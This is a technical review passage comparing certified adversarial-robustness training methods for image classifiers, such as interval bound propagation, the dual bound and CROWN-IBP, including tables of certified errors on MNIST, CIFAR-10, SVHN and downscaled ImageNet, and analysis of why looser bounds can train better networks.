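A method that needs less compute per training step can still need more over a full training run. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues ran IBP for 3,200 epochs, whereas Wong and colleagues ran the dual bound for 60. That is 53 times as many epochs, which more than cancels a 34-fold advantage in compute per epoch.

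Zhang and colleagues ran this long schedule on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units, then repeated it on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. On the four cards, training the large CIFAR-10 network took about 11 hours with IBP and about 25 with CROWN-IBP. The IBP run is equivalent to 45 hours on a single card, compared with 28 hours for the residual network trained with the dual bound. The comparison is rough, because Wong and colleagues do not say which card they used, and the IBP network has about twice as many hidden units. But it suggests that researchers used IBP's speed mostly to train larger networks for longer, rather than to reduce total computation.

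Gowal and colleagues also say that the speed of IBP let them use larger batches and search more training settings. Their largest IBP network had 1.8 million hidden units and classified ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each image has 12,288 input coordinates, so the exact dual bound would need at least that many vectors per image.

### Certifying the finished network

Certification happens once per test image and needs no gradients with respect to the weights, so a method that is too slow for training may still be practical. IBP is fast in both settings. Gowal and colleagues processed 60,000 training images in 3.5 seconds, so bounding the 10,000 MNIST test images should take less than a second. Most of the tighter verifiers take seconds or minutes per image.

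Gowal and colleagues gave their mixed-integer solver up to ten minutes per image, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could have taken up to 69 days on one machine. In practice, few images reached the limit on networks trained for certification. For the small network trained with the dual bound, the solver ran out of time on 3 images at radius 0.1, 18 at radius 0.2 and 58 at radius 0.3. Even at radius 0.3, these timeouts could have raised the certified error by at most 0.58 percentage points.

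For networks with ordinary or PGD training, the same procedure produced no useful bound on the error within the time limits. The ImageNet network was too large for the solver despite its IBP training, so Gowal and colleagues certified it with interval bounds alone.

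## Which bound trains the network with the lowest certified error?

Among the single networks published in 2017 and 2018, those trained with IBP had the lowest certified errors on MNIST at radii from 0.1 to 0.4 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network trained with the dual bound had the lowest certified error. The papers used different networks, verifiers and amounts of computation. Allowing for those differences shrinks some of the gaps and widens others.

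### The dual bound against the semidefinite bound

Wong and Kolter reported a certified error of 5.82% on MNIST at radius 0.1, compared with 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite method. Their network had a clean error of 1.80%, while the same architecture with ordinary training had a clean error of 1.07%.

Most of that 29-point drop came from the choice of network. The semidefinite method could handle only one hidden layer, while Wong and Kolter used two convolutional layers and a fully connected one. On a network of the same size as Raghunathan and colleagues', the dual bound gave 26% error, so the change of bound accounts for 9 points of the drop and the change of architecture for the other 20.

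The 9-point gap between the two small networks doesn't show which is more robust, because each network's certified error was computed with the bound used to train it. The tighter semidefinite solver of 2020 lowered one network's certified error from 35% to 14.8% on a sample of 500 images, well below the 26% of the dual-trained network.

Wong and Kolter's method also worked on harder data, but it reduced accuracy more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the certified error at radius 0.1 was 34.53%, and the clean error was 21.73%, compared with 9.36% for ordinary training.

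### DiffAI, MixTrain and learned verifiers

Mirman and colleagues' DiffAI could train with boxes or zonotopes. Its published results are hard to compare with the others because its radii are normalised. Gowal and colleagues confirmed the conversion of the radii with Mirman and colleagues and listed the figures in an appendix. At roughly 2/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffAI's certified error was about 65% for the better of its small networks and about 76% for the better of its large ones. IBP's small and large networks had certified errors of 56.43% and 54.78%.

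The DiffAI figures were measured on 500 test images, so they have a sampling error of about 2 points either way. They also come from DiffAI's own verifiers, while the IBP figures come from an exact solver. At this radius, interval bounds overstated the error of the largest IBP network by almost 6 points, so the choice of verifier could explain much of the gap between the small networks, but it is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the larger ones. Since DiffAI also used interval arithmetic, this comparison reflects the training recipe more than the difference between boxes and zonotopes.

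The same appendix reports certified errors of about 62% and 58% for *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) at a similar radius. These are worse than IBP's, but MixTrain's clean errors were 28.9% and 22.1%, compared with 39.54% and 37.28% for the IBP networks of similar size. A user who cares mostly about clean accuracy might well prefer MixTrain.

Dvijotham and colleagues' experiment with learned verifiers is a cleaner test of tight against loose bounds. With the tighter bound, their best certified errors were 4.44% on MNIST at 0.1 and 73.33% on CIFAR-10 at 0.03, about 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than with interval bounds. A few months later, Gowal and colleagues' IBP network had a certified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using interval bounds alone. Changes to the training recipe, network size and training length thus seem to have reduced certified error more than the tighter bound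 did.

### Larger networks trained with the dual bound

Random projections let Wong and colleagues train larger networks with the dual bound. The table below shows their results, all computed with the exact dual bound at test time. The last column gives the lowest error of any cascade.

| Data set and radius | Small | Large | Residual | Best cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.99% | 3.67% | – | 3.13% |
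| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.10% | 45.66% | – | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.75% | 46.59% | 46.11% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.25% | 83.43% | 78.22% | 70.95% |

The cascade figures do not belong in a ranking of certified errors because they are not proven bounds for the whole cascade. Gowal and colleagues also left cascades out of their comparison, but their reason was that anyone can build a cascade from networks trained with any method.

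The larger networks did better at the small radii, but at the large radii the large network did worse than the small one on both data sets. The best single result at 8/255 was the residual network's certified error of 78.22%, but that network misclassified 71.33% of unaltered photographs, compared with 90% for always guessing the same class.

On MNIST at 0.1, Wong and colleagues also varied width and depth separately. Their narrowest network, with 4 and 8 filters in its two convolutional layers, had a certified error of 6.51%. Widening it to 32 and 64 filters lowered the error to 4.79%, but doubling that width raised it to 5.27%, which they attributed to overfitting. Depth helped more, with errors of 5.28%, 4.37% and 4.20% for networks with two, four and six narrow convolutional layers.

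Training settings mattered about as much. Wong and colleagues trained the small network without projections, using the same architecture and bound as Wong and Kolter, and its certified error was 4.48% instead of 5.82%. They trained for 60 epochs instead of 100, raised the radius from 0.01 over the first 20 epochs, and then halved the learning rate every 10. The 1.34-point gain is almost as large as the one later claimed for IBP at this radius.

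### IBP against the dual bound

To compare the methods directly, Gowal and colleagues trained their own networks with the dual bound, using the schedule and learning rate proposed by Wong and colleagues. They certified both these networks and their IBP networks with the same mixed-integer solver. Each row shows the best network they found for each method.

| Data set and radius | Dual: clean | Dual: PGD | Dual: certified | IBP: clean | IBP: PGD | IBP: certified |
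|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 18.10% | 32.41% | 37.96% | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |

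IBP's lead on MNIST grows with the radius, from 0.78 points at 0.1 to almost 19 at 0.3. At 0.4, the IBP network's certified error was 14.88%. The only exact-solver figure at that radius for a network trained with the dual bound is Tjeng and colleagues' 48.98%, for the small network.

At the larger radii, the dual-trained networks' error on unperturbed images is already higher than the IBP networks' certified error. Better verification could not reverse this ranking, because a network's certified error cannot be lower than its clean error. On MNIST at 0.3, the dual-trained network misclassified 13.52% of clean digits, while the IBP network provably misclassifies at most 8.05% under any attack within the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the dual-trained network's clean error was 71.03%, compared with a certified error of 67.96% for IBP.

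The results on SVHN are nearly tied. IBP's lead of 0.36 percentage points amounts to about 94 of the 26,000 test images, and Dvijotham and colleagues' learned verifier had already reached a certified error of 37.56%, slightly below IBP's 37.60%, without using an exact solver.

### Which baselines the headline figures use

The introduction to the IBP paper lists three improvements in certified error: from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at 0.1, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first and last baselines are Wong and colleagues' published results for the dual bound, but the middle one is not a dual-bound result.

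The 19.32% comes from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019). Their method adds a penalty that reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, so a mixed-integer solver has fewer cases to split when it checks the trained network. It does not minimise a bound on the worst-case loss. The dual bound's published error at 0.3 was 43.10%, and Gowal and colleagues' retrained version had 26.92%. Reading the 19.32% as the dual bound's error therefore understates IBP's lead over the dual bound.

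IBP's lead over Xiao and colleagues' network may be smaller than it looks. That network's PGD error at 0.3 was 7.95%, compared with 6.12% for IBP. The 11 points between its PGD error and its certified error of 19.32% must come from images where PGD missed an attack and images the solver could not settle, and Gowal and colleagues' table does not separate the two. If most are solver failures, the two networks could be almost equally robust, and IBP's advantage would be that its network is much easier to certify.

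For CIFAR-10, Dvijotham and colleagues had already reported a certified error of 73.33%, which is lower than 78.22%. Their result is for a radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255, which is slightly easier than 8/255. IBP's certified error rises by about 3 points per brightness level (1/255) between 2/255 and 8/255, so the smaller radius probably lowers their error by about 1 point. Compared with 73.33%, IBP's improvement would be about 5.4 points, or about 6.4 after adjusting for the easier radius, instead of 10.

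### The effect of the verifier

On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1, Wong and colleagues' certified error of 3.67% uses the dual bound as the verifier, whereas IBP's 2.23% uses an exact solver. The same solver gives 3.01% for the retrained dual network, which cuts IBP's reported advantage by about half, from 1.44 points to 0.78, or 78 test images. The gap is almost the same when each network is verified with the bound used to train it, since interval bounds alone give the IBP network a certified error of 2.92%.

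The choice of verifier makes a much larger difference at 0.3, where the dual bound's published error was 43.10% and the solver's figure for the retrained network was 26.92%. The two networks were trained separately, so the verifier may not account for the whole 16-point gap. The retrained network's PGD error was 26.16%, so even a perfect verifier could lower the solver's figure by less than 1 point.

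The same check works for the other MNIST radii and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In each case the dual network's PGD error is higher than IBP's certified error, which proves that the IBP network has the lower worst-case error on the test set. On SVHN and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two networks' ranges from PGD error to certified error overlap, so either network could have the lower worst-case error.

### Training radius, network size and computation

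On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues trained each method at all four radii and reported the best network for each test radius, so the dual bound had the same chance to benefit from larger training radii as IBP did. The dual bound did best when the training and test radii were equal, and its results worsened quickly as the training radius grew. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Gowal and colleagues do not mention giving the dual bound the 10% margin that IBP had, so the comparison there may favour IBP slightly.

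The difference in network size is more serious. Gowal and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network has 230,000 hidden units and 17 million weights. Their medium network, the largest they could train with the dual bound, has 47,000 units and 1.2 million weights. The following table compares certified errors on CIFAR-10 by network size. The IBP figures come from the exact solver, and the dual figures are those Wong and colleagues computed with the dual bound.

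| Network | Dual, 2/255 | IBP, 2/255 | Dual, 8/255 | IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52.75% | 56.43% | 79.25% | 72.93% |
| Medium | 46.59% | 54.78% | 83.43% | 72.33% |
| Large | – | 49.98% | – | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues treat their small and medium networks as equivalent to Wong and colleagues' small and large ones, although the numbers of hidden units differ somewhat. At 8/255, IBP leads by 6 points on the small network and 11 on the medium one, so its advantage does not depend on the large network. At 2/255, the dual bound leads by almost 4 points on the small network and 8 on the medium one, even with the weaker verifier, and IBP comes close only with the large network.

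Comparing bounds on networks of different sizes is fair when the goal is to choose a method under a fixed budget, because a bound that permits a larger network deserves credit for it. Determining which bound gives the better training signal on a given network requires holding the size fixed, and on CIFAR-10 the answer then depends on the perturbation radius.

IBP also used far more computation on CIFAR-10. When Gowal and colleagues cut training from 3,200 epochs to 350 and the batch size from 1,600 images to 50, IBP's certified error at 8/255 was 71.70%. This was about 4 points higher than with the long run, but still below the dual bound's 78.22%. On SVHN, cutting training from 2,200 epochs to 240 raised the certified error by less than 1 point.

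Selection among runs probably makes the reported errors a little too low. Gowal and colleagues tried two final values for the weight on the clean loss, along with several network sizes and radii, and reported the lowest errors. For MNIST at 0.4, they also published the spread over ten runs of the large network. The median certified error from interval bounds was 16.33%, and the middle half of the runs fell between 16.00% and 16.74%. The network in their main results had 15.01% by the same measure, 1.3 points below the median. Even the median is far lower than any error the dual bound achieved at that radius.

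### CIFAR-10 at 2/255

The direct comparison at this radius understates how well the dual bound does. It gives certified errors of 49.96% for the dual bound and 49.98% for IBP, a difference of two images. Wong and colleagues' published networks had certified errors of 46.59% and 46.11% when verified with the dual bound, and an exact solver could only lower those figures. The network retrained for the comparison was at least 3.4 points worse than either, even though it was verified with the stronger method.

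Gowal and colleagues write that their versions of the competing methods "closely match or beat published results". This holds for the dual bound on MNIST and roughly holds at 8/255, but not at 2/255. The retrained network's clean error was also higher, at 36.01% compared with 31.28% for the published large network. The cause could be an unlucky run or a difference in architecture or data preparation.

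With the published networks as the baseline, training with the dual bound gives a certified error almost 4 points lower than IBP at 2/255, with a much smaller network. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this is the one setting where IBP is worse, and say that in their experience the dual bound is more effective at small radii. IBP had a slightly lower clean error, 29.84% compared with 31.72% for the residual network trained with the dual bound.

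### ImageNet at reduced size

The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP classifies downscaled ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. They used a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level. No earlier method had produced a certified error below the trivial level on this data.

| Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
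| PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The network's certified error is lower than the 99.9% error of a classifier that always gives the same answer, but it has certificates for only about 613 of the 10,000 validation images. It classifies 16% of unperturbed images correctly and has certificates for fewer than four in ten of those.

The network trained against PGD has no certificate for any image, but it resisted the attack on 30% of images, compared with 9% for the IBP network. If PGD's failure to find an adversarial example reliably indicated that none existed, the uncertified network would be by far the better classifier at this radius, both with and without an attacker. The IBP result shows that interval bounds remain computable and non-trivial on a network with 1.8 million hidden units. The IBP network is close to useless as a defense, and Gowal and colleagues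 say its results are far worse than the accuracy of larger ordinary networks.

### Attempts to reproduce the IBP results

Later groups came close to IBP's original result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but did not quite match it with the plain method. Shi and colleagues' plain IBP baseline had a certified error of 69.43%, and Lyu and colleagues' IBP-trained network had 70.10%. The original result was 68.44% using interval bounds alone, which is the right comparison because the later groups did not use the exact solver.

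Both are within 2 points of the original and far below the 78.22% of the best single network trained with the dual bound. They also suggest that the very long schedule was not essential, since Shi and colleagues used one twentieth as many epochs and their improved recipe beat even the 67.96% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with an exact solver.

Reaching such results took care, because IBP's stability seems to depend on a schedule that suits the network and the data. Gowal and colleagues describe IBP as stable, and their ten MNIST runs at radius 0.3 gave consistent accuracy under PGD, but Morawiecki and colleagues had trouble with the same recipe.

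## Why can a looser bound train a better network?

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful on an ordinary network, but IBP training changes the network until they are nearly exact. Tighter bounds also often produce a loss that is hard to minimise with gradient descent. Good evidence supports both effects, but together they don't fully explain why IBP trains better networks than tighter bounds do at large radii and worse ones at small radii.

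### The advantage depends on the radius

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with different bounds at five radii. The table gives the certified errors.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% |
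| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% |

The dual bound does better by 7 points at 2/255, but IBP does better at 6/255. Each network was evaluated with the same bound used to train it, so interval bounds may overstate IBP's error at 2/255, as they did for Gowal and colleagues' network. At the larger radii, IBP does better even though its bound is the loosest of the three.

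### How the network adapts

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how well a network suits interval bounds with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{width of the smallest interval that contains every output}}{\text{width of the interval from IBP}}.$$

A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means its intervals are far too wide. For the margin of the two-input network at radius 1, the true range is 1.2 wide and IBP's interval is 3.6 wide, so the tightness is 1/3.

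For a network without ReLUs, the ratio between the true output radii and IBP's can be computed exactly. If the layers have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and $\epsilon$ is the vector of input radii, the true output radii are $|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon$ and IBP's are $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon$. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel.

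The exact ratio is hard to compute for ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues take its limit as the radius shrinks to zero. In that limit, no unit switches between on and off, and the formula applies to the units that are on. They checked this estimate against a mixed-integer solver on a small MNIST network. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, the training radius, and 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

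In the two-input network at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, both hidden units are on. Each input affects the margin along two paths, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −0.4. The true effect is their sum, 0.6, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 1.4, so the tightness is $0.6/1.4 \approx 0.43$. IBP would be exact if both weights had the same sign. It is also exact where $x_1 + x_2$ is slightly negative, because the first unit is then off and only one path remains.

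Random weights make cancellation common. For a linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and normally distributed weights, the ratio of the expected widths is

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. With 500 units this is about 0.056. With $L$ layers, the ratio is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, where $n$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Six layers with hidden widths of 500 give at most 0.00018, so on average IBP's intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide. Tightness therefore falls slowly with width but exponentially with depth.

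Shi and colleagues' smaller starting weights cannot change the ratio of IBP's width to the true width, because scaling the weights changes both widths by the same factor.

Training can change the ratio, however. Mao and colleagues split the IBP loss into the loss at the unperturbed input and the extra loss caused by the interval. They proved that, to first order, a small gradient step that lowers the extra loss cannot lower the tightness. The proof covers only linear networks, and it assumes that every input-output pair has the same tightness and that a weight change affects the true widths proportionally less than IBP's widths. The proof gives a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

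In those experiments, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached a tightness of 0.98 when trained with IBP at large radii, whereas PGD training barely changed its tightness. The next table compares three training methods on a four-layer convolutional network. COLT, a method by Balunović and Vechev, trains with a tighter linear relaxation and uses no interval bounds. Its error rates come from earlier publications.

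| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 18.8% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 21.6% | 39.3% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 37.0% | 48.7% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 30.7% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 57.8% | 69.0% |

IBP training makes intervals tight. But COLT has a much lower certified error at 2/255 with a tightness of only 0.009, so a stronger verifier can certify a network even when its intervals are loose.

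### What tight intervals cost

A network with exact intervals must satisfy strict conditions on its weights. In a linear network with one hidden layer, all paths with nonzero weight from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If no weight is zero and there are $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the overall matrix are free, and these determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 of the 100 signs are free.

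Zero weights and inactive units remove paths, as in the two-input network when the first unit is off, and this relaxes the conditions. This may be one reason Lyu and colleagues found that most units in their IBP-trained network were always off.

Training for tight intervals makes the network less accurate on unperturbed images. In the table, the IBP network misclassifies 37.0% of these images at 2/255, compared with 18.8% for the PGD network, and at 8/255 the figures are 57.8% and 30.7%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the radius. On a smaller network, Mao and colleagues found that training for tight intervals raised the certified error at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and lowered it at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above.

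The regularisation also limits the benefit of depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 and counted the training images that IBP could certify. The count peaked at seven layers and then fell. Overfitting cannot explain a decline on training images. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that the deepest networks had to give up more capacity in order to keep the intervals narrow.

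Extra width helped more reliably, but the gains were small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network lowered IBP's certified error at 2/255 from 44.15% to 43.82%. Mao and colleagues write that more width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but in their own results, the IBP network's certified error at 8/255 rose from 65.83% to 66.02%.

Much of the regularisation appears unnecessary. SABR, a later method, applies IBP to a smaller box inside the ball, so its loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. At a radius of 2/255, shrinking the box lowered both clean and certified error until the box's radius was 40% of the full radius, where tightness dropped below 0.5. The size of the propagated box largely determined tightness, whatever the radius at which the network had to be robust.

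### What interval-certified networks can represent

Accurate networks with tight intervals exist, even though the trained networks have high clean error. In *Universal approximation with certified networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some ReLU network has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the function's true range on every box in the region.

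Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved a limit that seems to contradict this. As Mao and colleagues summarise it, IBP cannot precisely approximate a function with points of non-invertibility. An example is $|x|$, which falls and then rises, so $x$ and $-x$ give the same value.

The simplest network for $|x|$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x$ between $-a$ and $a$, the true range is 0 to $a$. Each unit can reach $a$, but not both at once. IBP bounds the units separately and adds the results, so it gives 0 to $2a$.

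A larger network can prevent most of this double counting. Divide the heights from 0 to 1 into steps of size $\delta$, and let $c_k(x)$ be $(x - k\delta)/\delta$, cut off below 0 and above 1. This is the fraction of step $k$ that $x$ fills. For $|x| \le 1$,

$$|x| = \delta \sum_k \min\big(1,\; c_k(x) + c_k(-x)\big).$$

ReLUs can compute the minimum, because $\min(1, s) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$. IBP still adds the contributions from both ends of the interval, but the cap at 1 removes the double counting in every step that either end fills completely. Only a step that both ends fill partly can cause an error, and that error is at most $\delta/2$.

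With $\delta = 0.1$ and $x$ between −0.35 and 0.35, the upper bound is 0.4, compared with 0.7 from the simple network and a true maximum of 0.35. But for $x$ between −0.02 and 0.02, the bound is 0.04, twice the true maximum. Smaller steps reduce the largest error, but there is always a smaller interval on which the bound is twice the true maximum.

No ReLU network computes $|x|$ with exact interval bounds on every interval. On a very small interval around zero, the ReLU cut-offs can no longer remove the effect of double counting. For the upper bound to be exact at both ends, every unit that affects the result would have to reach its extreme value at both ends. A first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of $x$, so it can reach its extreme value at both ends only if it is constant.

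The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a fixed error and a different network for each tolerance, whereas the second rules out a single network with no error at any scale. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find a good network or that the network will be small. In the example, halving the tolerance doubles the number of steps.

### A perfect optimiser would prefer the tighter bound

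Adaptation explains why loose intervals do less harm than one would expect, but not why a tighter bound would do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues made this precise in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). Suppose one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, and take the weights with which the looser one certifies the most images. The tighter one certifies all of those images with the same weights, so its best weights must certify at least as many.

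One such pair is IBP and hBox, a hybrid zonotope that keeps the exact linear relations between units and uses an interval only for the output of each unstable ReLU. Although better weights exist, training with hBox did not find them, and it gave higher certified errors than IBP in all six of the group's main comparisons.

The argument is incomplete because it concerns the number of certified images in a fixed set, while training minimises cross-entropy on the training images and the experiments count certificates on test images. Those differences could explain some of hBox's disadvantage. Jovanović and colleagues focused on the optimisation and identified two properties that might make it harder.

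### Jumps in the loss

The first property is continuity. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can cause only a tiny change in the bound. CROWN fails this test because it switches between two lower lines for an unstable ReLU. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, one trainable number $w$, and the output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1.$$

The pre-activation ranges from $w - 1$ to $w + 1$. When $w$ is between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the flat line $z = 0$, and the lower bound is 1. When $w$ is just above 0, CROWN uses the line $z = \hat z$, and the lower bound is $w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. The gradient is 0 just before the drop and 1 just after it, so it does not reflect the drop.

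The hBox relaxation is discontinuous where an unstable unit becomes stable, because it switches from an independent interval to an exact linear relation. IBP and the fixed-slope dual bound are both continuous. The dual bound's slope $u/(u - l)$ approaches 1 as $l$ rises to zero and 0 as $u$ falls to zero, which matches the slopes used for stable units.

### Curvature in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues call the second property sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient and write the final bound as a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. IBP and hBox have a sensitivity of 1, so their bounds are piecewise linear. The dual bound divides by $u - l$ at every unstable unit, and later layers combine these fractions. For two hidden layers of $M$ units, its sensitivity can reach $6M^2$,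 or 60,000 when $M = 100$. CROWN's can be just as high.

A high-degree function can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. But the figures of up to 60,000 are only upper limits on the degree, and they don't account for the coefficients, which can make even a polynomial of very high degree almost straight over the range that matters.

The table shows certified errors after training and certifying with the same relaxation, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other data sets. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness separately on an ordinary MNIST network. They plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify against the radius and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

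| Relaxation | Area | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 26.0% | 13.2% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 43.0% | 16.3% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 29.5% | 24.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Dual bound, DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 35.8% | 30.2% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
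| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 42.7% | 29.8% | 76.6% | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest relaxation, but it is the only one with both good properties, and it has the best result in every column of the table. The only network in the experiments that did better with another relaxation was a fully connected one on Fashion-MNIST, which had a certified error of 58.9% with CROWN-IBP and 59.6% with IBP. The results held when the group changed the starting weights, the optimiser and the learning rate.

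However, the two properties do not predict the ranking of the other relaxations well. CROWN-IBP lacks both but beats hBox and the dual bound, which each lack only one, in three of the four columns. Continuity and sensitivity as Jovanović and colleagues define them may therefore be too coarse to predict how well a relaxation trains.

A more controlled experiment tested continuity separately. The group deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. In one version, they widened both ends by a constant $\omega$. In the others, the amount varied between 0 and $\omega$ and jumped back to 0 at regular points, where the setting $F$ is the number of jumps per unit of distance. These versions are tighter than the first but discontinuous.

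With $\omega = 1$ on MNIST at radius 0.3, the continuous version had an average certified error of 20.0%. The tighter version had an error of 18.2% with $F = 1$, but 43.0% with $F = 1{,}000$. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not the harm from very many.

Jovanović and colleagues also searched for modified relaxations with better properties. Removing one fault usually introduced another or made the relaxation looser, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

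### How the loss behaves during training

Lee and colleagues studied the same problem by tracking the loss during training. On CIFAR-10 at a target radius of 8/255, the dual bound started with the lowest loss, 0.85, followed by CROWN-IBP at 1.20 and IBP at 1.64. The order changed as the radius grew, and by the end IBP had the lowest certified error of the three.

At each step, Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. Both quantities stayed small for IBP. The dual bound had unstable gradients early in training, and CROWN-IBP had them around the middle. They concluded that tight bounds lead the network to weights that suit small radii, and that the rough loss then prevents it from adapting to larger ones. This would explain why the dual bound does better at 2/255, where training ends before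 the radius becomes large.

In their theory, the roughness comes from the linear function that each method uses to bound the margin over the ball. If that function's slopes change a lot when the weights change, the gradient of the loss can change a lot too. IBP's function is a constant, so its slopes are always zero and it avoids this source of instability. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on the roughness, and it assumes that parts of the bound vary smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues objected that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are discontinuous and so violate the theorem's assumptions.

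A smoother loss alone doesn't guarantee a better network. When Lee and colleagues gave every unstable unit in CROWN-IBP a flat lower line, the loss became smoother, but the bounds were looser and the trained network was worse. They then chose the lower slopes with one gradient step per batch, which made the bound tighter while keeping many slopes at zero. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the method reached certified errors of 49.42% at 2/255 and 69.70% at 8/255, better than IBP at both radii. Since it changed tightness and smoothness together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

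### Smoothing the loss directly

If roughness is what holds tight bounds back, then smoothing the loss without changing the bound should help them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the weights $\theta$ with its average over random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta + \eta).$$

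For any loss that doesn't grow too fast, this average is continuous and has derivatives of every order. In the one-unit example, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ turns the jump at $w = 0$ into a steep slope of about −3.5, so the gradient now reflects that raising $w$ will make the bound worse. If $\sigma$ is too small, the loss stays rough, and if it is too large, smoothing also removes the useful minima.

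The average has no simple formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) needs no gradients from the bound. It draws random changes $\eta$ to the weights $\theta$, compares the losses at $\theta + \eta$ and $\theta - \eta$, and moves the weights in the direction of lower loss. Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed copies of the weights, which takes far less computation than PGPE.

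Balauca and colleagues first trained a three-layer network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights and certified it with a complete verifier. The table gives the certified errors. They call CROWN by its other name, DeepPoly.

| Data set and radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 8.77% | 12.98% | 9.96% | 8.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 22.77% | 26.00% | 33.31% | 25.72% |
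| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.31% | 65.91% | 63.28% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.28% | 78.25% | 77.03% | 77.81% |

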